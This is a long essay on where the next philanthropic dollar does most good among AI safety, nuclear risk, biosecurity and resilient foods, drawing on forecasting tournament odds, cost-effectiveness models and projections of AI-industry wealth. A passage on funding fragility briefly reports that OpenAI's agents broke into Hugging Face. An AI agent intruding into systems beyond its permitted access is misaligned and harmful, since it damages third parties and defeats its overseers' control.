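The largest set of comparable forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting short-term events, mostly in politics and economics. The rest were experts, some specializing in a particular risk. All participants forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts.

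For each danger, they estimated the probability that it would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the probability that it would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 beside Ord's odds. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the others come from the institute's companion article on AI.

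| Risk | Ord, existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Specialists, extinction | Superforecasters, mass death | Specialists, mass death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | – | 0.8% | – |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | – | 1% | – |

The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but only half as likely to cause mass death. In the specialists' columns, about 30 AI experts forecast the AI risk and 13 nuclear experts forecast the nuclear risk. If AI experts are more alarmist about their own subject than nuclear experts are about theirs, the comparison overstates the risk from AI relative to nuclear weapons.

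Ord's definition is also broader than extinction. If an AI took permanent control of the world but kept most people alive, Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe, but the tournament would not count it as extinction. This could explain some of the gap between his 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, but probably not most of it, because they put even mass death at only 2.13%.

The specialists put the risk of mass death from nuclear weapons at twice the superforecasters' estimate, and the risk of extinction at seven times their estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter. Others doubted that even a global nuclear war would, and some suspected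 that arms control campaigners had shaped the research. The dispute matters for ALLFED because plans for growing food without sunlight are much less useful if smoke from a nuclear war wouldn't block the sun.

### How the ranking changes

The next table applies these odds to the break-even condition, still assuming equal tractability. Annual spending is $600 million for AI safety and $30 million for nuclear philanthropy. The last two columns add $2 billion of government money to the nuclear side, the figure Denkenberger and colleagues give for the 2021 nonproliferation budget of the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads. One column counts each government dollar as worth five cents from a good foundation, and the other counts it in full. Each cell shows where the next dollar does more good, and by what factor.

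| Whose odds, and of what | AI risk as a multiple of nuclear risk | Philanthropy only | State money at 5% | State money in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 100 | AI, 5 | AI, 22 | AI, 340 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 5.1 | Nuclear, 4 | AI, 1.1 | AI, 17 |
| Specialists, extinction | 5.5 | Nuclear, 4 | AI, 1.2 | AI, 18 |
| Superforecasters, mass death | 0.5 | Nuclear, 38 | Nuclear, 9 | AI, 1.8 |
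| Specialists, mass death | 1.5 | Nuclear, 13 | Nuclear, 3 | AI, 5 |

A donor who accepts Ord's odds should prefer AI safety however they count government money. For everyone else, the choice depends on how much government money counts. All four sets of tournament odds favor nuclear work if it is ignored and AI safety if it is counted in full. If each government dollar counts as five cents, the choice also depends on whether the donor wants to prevent extinction or mass death.

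Using the specialists' estimates instead of the superforecasters' makes little difference to how AI ranks against nuclear weapons. The specialists were much more worried about AI, but they were also more worried about nuclear weapons, and the ranking depends only on the ratio between the two risks. People who disagree about whether the risk from AI is 0.4% or 3% may therefore still have reason to give to the same cause.

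The last column is unfair to nuclear work in one respect, because it includes government spending on nuclear risk but not what governments and AI companies spend on making AI safe. The mass-death rows count a disaster that killed 11% of humanity the same as one that killed 90%, so a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible would also need to know how likely different death tolls are.

The comparison depends as much on the budgets as on the odds. The projections for 2026 imply a philanthropic break-even ratio of about 60. At that ratio, AI safety's advantage on Ord's odds falls from a factor of 5 to 1.6, and nuclear work's advantage on the superforecasters' extinction odds rises from a factor of 4 to 12.

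The tournament's organisers also asked participants how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, and both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. They then asked participants to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of that to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they thought AI deserved less money in total but was underfunded at the margin. The wording may also have contributed to the difference, since the first question mentioned existential risk and the second mentioned catastrophic risk.

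The tournament forecasters' preference for AI at the margin made sense in 2022. AI safety philanthropy was then roughly $110 million a year and nuclear philanthropy about $47 million, so the break-even ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk was only 2.3, well below the superforecasters' ratio of 5.1 for extinction. By 2025 the same odds favoured nuclear work, because AI safety's budget had grown about fivefold and the nuclear budget had shrunk. Citing the tournament as evidence that the next dollar should go to AI therefore relies on outdated budgets.

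### The same calculation for biological risk

On the same assumptions, Ord's risk estimates suggest that Coefficient Giving should put its next dollar into biosecurity rather than AI safety, although they are also the strongest published support for preferring AI to nuclear work. Coefficient spent 5.4 times as much on AI safety as on biosecurity in 2025, so its next dollar does more good in AI safety only if AI is more than 5.4 times as dangerous as disease. Ord thinks AI is about three times as dangerous, which favours biosecurity by a factor of 1.8.

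The superforecasters, however, thought AI was about 32 times as likely as all pathogens together to cause extinction, which favours AI safety by a factor of six. But they thought AI and pathogens were almost equally likely to cause mass death, which favours biosecurity by a factor of almost five.

These results are less reliable than the nuclear ones. Because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, the organisers asked about pathogens only in one survey after the tournament, and the participants never debated those forecasts. Governments also spend heavily on public health, and counting that spending would make the next dollar for biosecurity look less valuable.

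### How the forecasts have aged

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers tried to reward careful thinking by giving prizes for predicting other participants' answers. The superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. This might mean that good judges are less worried, or only that these superforecasters are good at guessing what other superforecasters think.

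The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the short-range questions that now have answers. Both the specialists and the superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of it, the specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

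Across all the resolved questions, however, the specialists and the other group were about equally accurate. People who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about the long-range risks than people who did badly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

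The rapid progress does suggest that the superforecasters' odds for AI were too low, because those odds partly reflected doubts that powerful AI would arrive at all. In the survey after the tournament, 78 of them estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and their median rose from 0.225% to 1%. If the whole group's 0.38% rose proportionally, it would be 1.7%, or 23 times their nuclear figure. That is just above the break-even ratio of 20, so counting only philanthropic money, the next dollar would do about as much good in either field. This calculation assumes that such an AI would not change the risk of nuclear war, an assumption many nuclear experts doubt.

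The forecasts for 2030 look the least trustworthy because the superforecasters made them before ChatGPT existed. They gave nuclear weapons a 0.5% chance of causing mass death by 2030, 50 times the 0.01% they gave AI.

Other estimates of the risk from AI vary even more. The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates ranging from Ord's 10% down to 0.0005%, a factor of 20,000, although their definitions and dates differ. The later survey of AI researchers that Jones cites found medians of 5% and 10%, close to Ord's estimate. The survey covered only AI, so it can't show how the same researchers would compare AI with nuclear war.

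### ALLFED's models

Comparing risks and budgets leaves out tractability. A few researchers have tried to include it by estimating how much risk a particular project removes per dollar. Denkenberger and colleagues did this for resilient foods and AI safety, and reported at least 98% confidence that the next dollar does more good in resilient foods.

The estimates come from a Monte Carlo model, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. One version took several key inputs from a survey of researchers. Anders Sandberg, a co-author who has also worked on AI risk, chose the inputs for the other. The table gives the average values for the nuclear part of each version.

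| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war each year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of the preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

In Sandberg's version, a 0.5% chance each year for 75 years adds up to about 37%. Multiplying that by a 7% loss gives an expected loss of 2.6% of humanity's potential. Preparation would cost $40 million and prevent a fifth of that loss, or about half a percentage point, so each hundredth of a percentage point prevented costs about $800,000.

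The AI half of the model starts from a chance of catastrophe of about 5%. It supposes that 500 safety researchers will be at work when dangerous AI arrives, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. An extra researcher costs $6 million over a career and eventually brings the total number of added researchers to 2.3. The first researchers added do about 1.4 times as much good as the average one, because returns are logarithmic. The risk removed per dollar is therefore

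0.05 × (0.03 / 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 / $6,000,000

or about $60 million for each hundredth of a percentage point. These average inputs make resilient foods look about 75 times as cost-effective. The full simulation gives smaller ratios of 10 to 20 for the whole food programme, probably because AI safety turns out to be extremely effective in a few of the random draws, which pulls up its average. For the very next dollar, when resilient foods have had almost no money, Denkenberger and colleagues put the ratio at 100 in Sandberg's version and 400 in the survey version.

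A 2022 analysis made the comparison at the $3 billion mark for AI safety as a cautious choice, but the field has since passed that mark.

The comparison also favours resilient foods if only people alive today count. Denkenberger and colleagues put the cost of saving a life at $16–12,000 through AI safety and $0.20–400 through preparing for shocks that cut world harvests by about a tenth, compared with $900–7,000 through the charities that GiveWell recommends. Outsiders' estimates are less favourable to food preparedness. Among the evaluations that ALLFED lists, the research group CEARCH thought that campaigning for government food plans could be around 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell charity, while the independent researcher Vasco Grilo guessed that the work was roughly as cost-effective as GiveWell's best charities.

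### An outside estimate of $260 million

In Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, Marie Buhl examined a narrower project, pilots to show that food producers could quickly increase production of resilient foods in a nuclear winter. She estimated that the pilots would cost about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point of existential risk they removed, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. She spent 15–20 hours on the work in 2022, described herself as a junior generalist and gave the estimate little weight.

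Buhl started with a 0.18% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war this century, not far from Ord's 0.1%. She thought the pilots had a 15–60% chance of getting governments or philanthropists to adopt strong food plans, and that such plans would remove 5–30% of the risk after a nuclear winter. She based both ranges on intuition. She expected the pilots to cost $10–100 million.

The $260 million looks too high for these inputs. Multiplying their midpoints gives a reduction of about 0.012 percentage points for $55 million, or $47 million per 0.01 points. The gap probably comes from averaging the cost per unit of risk across many random draws. Suppose a $10 million project has an even chance of removing either one unit of risk or a hundredth of a unit. The cost per unit is then either $10 million or $1 billion, which averages $505 million. But a donor who funded many such projects would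 pay about $20 million per unit, because the successful projects would account for almost all the risk removed.

The difference matters because Rethink Priorities was looking for projects that cost less than $500 million per 0.01 points, and had a stricter target of $100 million. The pilots meet only the looser target at $260 million, but both at $47 million. Buhl later warned that changes in funding had probably made both targets outdated. She also thought the pilots were about ten times less cost-effective than developing cheap, very protective equipment for pandemics, which is another small point in favour of biosecurity.

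The next table compares the cost of reducing risk by 0.01 percentage points in each model. The middle column uses average or midpoint inputs, and the ranges come from the full simulations.

| Work | Middle inputs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, survey version | $500,000, nuclear war only | $50,000 to $50 million |
| Resilient foods, Sandberg's version | $800,000 | $125,000 to $3.3 million |
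| Food pilots, Rethink Priorities | $47 million | $2.2 million to $2.7 billion |
| AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues | $60 million | $10 million to $5 billion |

The large advantage for food disappears when the AI safety figure from ALLFED's researchers is compared with Buhl's outside estimate for food instead of their own. Buhl's pilots and AI safety cost about the same, and their ranges overlap almost completely. Buhl estimated the average value of a whole programme, so the first dollars might do better, but it would be hard to justify assuming they do 100 times better.

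### The disagreement about nuclear war

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) reran an earlier version of ALLFED's model with different inputs. The original inputs had given 95% confidence that the next dollar would do more good in alternative foods than in AI safety, and Sempere's gave about 50%. He still thought this was a good result for a small organisation, since ALLFED might well be as good a use of money as the field most donors preferred. But a 50% chance favours neither field, so it isn't the strong reason to move money that 95% would be.

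Most of the disagreement is about how much lasting damage a nuclear war would do. The survey version's averages put the expected loss from nuclear war over 20 years at about 5% of humanity's potential, which is fifty times Ord's figure for a whole century. The same version's estimate of AI risk is about half of Ord's. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because Denkenberger and colleagues count lasting harm short of a complete catastrophe, such as an AI making permanent the worse values of a traumatised society.

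Denkenberger and colleagues argue that their result is robust because reversing it requires moving three to five of the most important inputs to their pessimistic ends at once. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, makes a similar argument about preparing for the loss of electricity and industry. They had to change four inputs in Sandberg's version and seven in the other to make AI safety come out ahead. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, giving 50–88% confidence that spending about $40 million on this preparation would do more good than AI safety.

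A test like this is only as reliable as the ranges the modellers choose. Sandberg assumed that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy between 5% and 10% of humanity's potential. Ord gave such a war a 5% chance this century and put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, which implies a loss of about 2%. That is below Sandberg's range, so the test would not cover Ord's view. Several inputs also tend to change together. Someone who doubts that nuclear winter would be severe will lower their estimates of both the damage from a war and the good that food plans could do.

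### Guesses about what safety work achieves

The weakest number in the AI half of ALLFED's model is the share of catastrophes that doubling safety work would avert. Denkenberger and colleagues used a range from 0.1% to 10%. With the other inputs unchanged, removing 0.01 percentage points of risk costs about $1.8 billion at the bottom of that range and $18 million at the top. This guess can therefore change the result by a factor of 100, which is larger than the factor in all but one cell of the table comparing AI and nuclear risk.

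No experiment can narrow the range much. Researchers can measure whether a technique catches a model lying, but not what fraction of possible AI catastrophes the technique would prevent. Parts of the food estimate are easier to test. ALLFED's proposed growth-chamber experiment would show whether crops survive, but not whether governments would follow a food plan during a war or whether civilisation would recover without one.

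The people who build these models also tend to work in the field they are assessing, since few others know or care enough to do it. ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers and eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four were affiliated with ALLFED. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged that this probably made resilient foods look better. The same problem affects an AI estimate from Coefficient Giving, which claims that outside donors can get two to five times the value of its main funder's marginal grants.

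Researchers with a stake in a model's result don't always bias every part of the model in the same direction. Denkenberger and colleagues slightly reduced the value of resilient foods in case a backup food supply made governments more willing to keep large nuclear arsenals. They judged this effect to be small based on the 1980s, when fear of nuclear winter may have helped cut arsenals by about 20%. They made no similar deduction for AI safety, although safety research can also backfire by making companies confident enough to release more dangerous systems.

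## Whether AI fortunes will enlarge the pool or tilt it

If the pool of money is fixed, every extra dollar for AI safety displaces a dollar for another cause. But AI has made some donors much richer, and a cause that gets a smaller share of a larger pool can still receive more money.

Suppose donors give $600 million a year to AI safety and $30 million to nuclear risk, so nuclear work gets a little under 5% of the total. If new fortunes raise the total tenfold, to $6.3 billion, nuclear groups gain as long as their share stays above 0.5%. With a 1% share they would receive $63 million, about twice as much as before.

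AI safety has not displaced any nuclear funding in this example, but the imbalance may be worse because the break-even ratio has risen from 20 to 99.

Biosecurity has a shortage of people who can run large projects. More money would not relieve it, and well-funded new AI safety groups could make it worse by hiring those people.

### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. That commitment was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

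The company has also set aside shares of its own. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund holding 5% of the company's shares, to which the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. The 5% is about 847 million shares, according to the stock market filing quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), and was worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83.

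About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares under a scheme in which the company matches their gifts. Anthropic says the founders' pledges, the staff scheme and the new fund together cover roughly 20% of its shares. Subtracting the founders' pledges and the fund leaves very roughly $100 billion for the staff pledges and the company match, though Anthropic has not published a breakdown.

Little of this can reach charities yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic's board will decide where the fund's money goes until the fund has permanent rules.

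### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave away about $41 million that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held.

Its giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million. At that pace it would commit about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9% of its holdings. American private foundations generally have to pay out 5% a year, which here would be more than $8 billion.

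The foundation hasn't said how much of its promised $25 billion will go to AI safety, and medical research could easily take most of it.

### Two projections from one calculation

The best-known estimate of the coming money is from Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) added up three pools of wealth and assumed their owners would want to spend 10% a year.

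| Pool | Assets | Giving at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $22 billion |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $90 billion | $9 billion |
| Anthropic's staff | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | $37 billion |

She thought the total could approach $100 billion a year if both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects about $40 billion, but he reached that figure by checking her inputs, so it is hardly independent support. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public discussion held in July by Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient helps fund, he called assets of perhaps $400 billion and a 10% spending rate reasonable but highly uncertain. Both figures are projections, and Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger's also depends on OpenAI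 completing its own listing.

Anthropic's part of the estimate now looks too low, because Ransohoff wrote before the company created its fund and before its valuation rose from $900 billion to $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's part looks much too high for the next year or two. If the OpenAI Foundation keeps committing $1.5 billion a year instead of the $22 billion she assumed, and her other assumptions hold, the total falls from $37 billion to $16.5 billion.

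Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who spoke alongside Berger, gave reasons why the estimate could be far too high or far too low. Rich people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year, even during earlier waves of philanthropy. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $4–6 billion a year. The comparison is slightly unfair to the estimate, because Ransohoff counted only wealth that its owners had already pledged or placed in charitable accounts.

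Reich also worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Americans keep about $300 billion in them. Berger was less concerned because the accounts pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich replied that some accounts can still pay out nothing for decades. But he also thought that people who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years would have a strong reason to give their money away before then.

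### How small a sliver would be enough

At Ransohoff's rate, donors would give $37 billion a year. Nuclear philanthropy, at about $30 million a year, is about 0.08% of that, and the $400,000 that ALLFED was seeking in late 2025 is about 0.001%.

The next table shows how much a field would receive from different shares of the new money. The lowest share roughly follows Reich's pessimistic case, and the highest follows Ransohoff's optimistic one.

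| New giving per year | 0.01% share | 0.1% share | 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.5 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| $16.5 billion | $1.7 million | $16.5 million | $165 million |
| $37 billion | $3.7 million | $37 million | $370 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

In every case except the lowest, a 0.1% share would replace the $15 million a year that nuclear work lost when MacArthur left. A 0.01% share would be too little even if the total were $100 billion. For a small field, then, the new donors' priorities matter at least as much as their wealth.

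SFF gave only about 0.5% of its 2025 round to catastrophic risks other than AI and biology. Even that share of $37 billion would be about $170 million, more than five times current nuclear philanthropy. But SFF exists to fund work on humanity's survival. Most of the new donors have made no such commitment and could easily give these fields nothing.

### What the donors have funded so far

The known gifts and plans are more varied than a simple preference for AI safety would predict.

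| Donor | Gift or plan | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new fund | No grants announced; effects on workers given as an example | Jobs |
| Anthropic itself | $200 million | Studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs |
| At least one Anthropic co-founder | Amount not announced | Savings accounts for American children |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million to 163 groups in 2026 | Community services, arts and local journalism |
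| OpenAI Foundation | First $100 million for life sciences | Alzheimer's and other diseases |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | AI resilience, including biological defence |
| Coefficient Giving | Commitment to GiveWell raised to $1 billion | Global health and poverty |
| Coefficient Giving | More than $1 billion expected in 2026 | AI safety |

Pollard quotes the US Treasury secretary on the co-founder's gift to the children's accounts. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the community grants as unrestricted money for groups including those that help people find housing or benefits. The table includes Coefficient because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though most of his fortune came from Facebook.

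Nothing in the table is meant for nuclear risk or for feeding people after a catastrophe. The OpenAI Foundation's biological defence work comes closest, but it is part of a programme on AI.

The table leaves out most of the money. The co-founders have not said how they will divide their $112 billion. Anthropic recorded $541 million in costs for matching staff donations in 2025, but did not say which causes the staff chose. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has spoken to a couple of Anthropic employees and expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Given his job, this expectation mostly reflects what he hopes will happen.

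### Where the new money might go

Some expect the windfall to ease funding shortages in every field. It can help even before it arrives, because existing donors spend faster when they expect others to join them. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell partly because it expected much more funding for that kind of work in future. Berger argued that donors who have cash now should fill the most urgent gaps, since fewer gaps will remain later.

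Nuclear work could benefit indirectly in the same way. If Anthropic's staff began funding AI safety groups that Coefficient now supports, Coefficient would have more money for other risks. Biosecurity would be most likely to benefit, because Coefficient already has a programme and staff for it. Nuclear policy would be less likely to benefit, since Coefficient did not make it a priority even when its AI budget was small.

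Others expect the new money to go mainly to AI. Berger predicted "historically large increases" in giving to AI safety and beneficial uses of AI. According to a column in DT Next, Ransohoff also expects the new philanthropy to focus on the transition to a world with advanced AI. This would be natural, since people who work on AI can judge an AI safety proposal quickly and probably know its author, while few of them know anyone who works on crisis hotlines.

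Berger thought new donors would follow the advice of organisations like his well under half the time. That gives nuclear groups thousands of potential donors to approach instead of a handful of foundations. This larger pool would help less if most of the donors had formed their views on catastrophic risk at the same company.

### Whether AI safety will run out of good projects

Some people hope that money for AI safety will overflow into other causes. Every field has a limited absorptive capacity, which is the amount it can spend well in a year with its existing people and projects. If AI safety reaches its limit, donors may look elsewhere.

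AI safety grantmakers are already stretched. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that there are 30 to 60 of them worldwide. If the field receives $1.85 billion in 2026, each will be responsible for $31–62 million on average. If a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion also went to AI safety, the average would rise to $93–185 million.

There may also be too few projects. Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that his team had looked for opportunities it was missing and was surprised to find so few excellent ones ready to start.

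More recent experience suggests that the field can grow quickly when funders hire more grantmakers. Coefficient roughly tripled its technical safety team in 2025, and the team's grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. Its staff thought the money did about as much good per dollar as before. They were judging their own grants, but if they are right, a shortage of grantmakers had limited useful spending more than a shortage of good projects. Grantmakers can also create projects by recruiting founders, as Hazell points out, so the amount the field can usefully spend may keep rising.

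Even if AI safety ran out of good projects to fund, the leftover money might not reach other catastrophic risks. Suppose a donor has $1 billion a year to give, ranks AI safety first, global health second and nuclear risk third, and moves down the list only when a cause has no good projects left. If AI safety can use only $600 million, the other $400 million goes to global health, which could use far more. Nuclear groups get nothing, however good their best proposals are. They would do better with a donor who compared individual projects across all three causes.

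Global health could absorb sums of this size. Berger noted that American foreign aid cuts in 2025 came to roughly $40 billion a year, so replacing them would use up the whole windfall. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* collects proposals for spending $50 billion a year effectively, including one to develop and distribute vaccines against diseases of the world's poorest people. Ransohoff herself thought that American charities, which already receive about $600 billion a year, could absorb another $50 billion without much trouble, but she doubted whether enough of their projects would appeal to these donors. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that existing charities do have the talent and speed to use AI wealth.

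The fields that lost money could use more, but not billions. The nuclear consortium's first round left more than $60 million of promising proposals unfunded, and a single Anthropic co-founder could cover that many times over. A sudden $1 billion would be much harder to spend well. A few interested donors would be enough for these fields, so they don't have to wait until AI safety has all the money it can use.

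### Funding that falls with AI share prices

This money can shrink quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The value of the co-founders' pledge therefore fell from about $150 billion to about $119 billion, although the shares were still above their offer price. The drop is more than 50 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025.

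MarketWatch also warned that insiders hold billions of shares they cannot yet sell, and that these could lower the price as they come onto the market. Staff's shares may therefore be worth less by the time they are free to donate them. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* pointed out that shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, had fallen sharply six months after its listing.

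Effective altruists lost an expected fortune when FTX went bankrupt, which also wrecked Longview's plans for nuclear grants. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, compares the money expected from the IPOs with FTX's. A total loss is much less likely this time, because Anthropic sells a product that many people use and FTX was a fraud. But a charity that had hired staff in expectation of pledged money would be in trouble even if Anthropic's shares only halved.

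Stan applies this worry to AI safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood relies on funding from Coefficient. If groups like Redwood come to depend on gifts of AI shares, outsiders' ability to investigate AI companies will rise and fall with the value of those companies.

Relying on AI fortunes is less of a problem for AI safety, because AI shares tend to do well when the technology is advancing quickly, which is also when safety work is most urgent. If progress stalled, both the money and the danger would shrink. But if share prices fell for another reason, such as higher interest rates or competition from cheaper models, there would be less money for safety work while the systems remained as dangerous as before.

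A fall in AI shares doesn't make nuclear war less likely, so a nuclear group that depended on donors whose wealth is in those shares could lose its budget in the middle of a crisis. Donors can reduce the problem by selling shares early and paying for several years of work at once. Charities can look for many medium-sized donors, as Wild Animal Initiative's director recommends after the collapse of FTX.

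### Donors with a stake in the companies

Many of the new donors own shares in the companies that AI safety groups are supposed to scrutinise. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. The fear is that donors will fund technical research that AI companies find useful, but not campaigns to slow those companies down.

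Giving the shares away doesn't fully remove the conflict. Suppose a co-founder owns $20 billion of Anthropic shares and has pledged 80% of them to charity. A law that slowed AI development and cut the share price by 10% would cost the co-founder $400 million personally and reduce the pledged donation by $1.6 billion. Even someone with no interest in personal wealth might hesitate to fund a campaign for that law, because it would leave less money for the other causes they care about.

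Some donors have tried to deal with this. A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well. Anthropic has promised that none of its fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving, which rules out using the fund to lobby either against regulation or for stricter laws. The company owns the fund outright and its board controls the grants, so a group that criticised Anthropic would have reason to wonder about its chances of getting one.

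Another reply is that people inside AI companies often understand the dangers well, and that refusing their money might only make safety groups smaller. This is a fair point about technical research, but a weaker one about groups that judge the companies or campaign against them, because the public has to believe those groups are free to say what they find. Such groups need donors without AI shares, or at least a grantmaker who controls the money after the donor has sold the shares.

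Reich recommended that new donors give through independent grantmakers such as Coefficient, mainly so they could give quickly without hiring a large staff. Such a grantmaker could also keep a donor's business interests from influencing individual grants, though Coefficient is an imperfect choice for this because its main donors have a connection to Anthropic.

The conflict of interest is much smaller for work on other catastrophic risks. A grant to grow crops in a simulated nuclear winter, or to keep a hotline open between India and Pakistan, is very unlikely to affect the price of AI shares. An Anthropic employee who worries that they can't judge AI safety groups impartially could fund either project without that concern.
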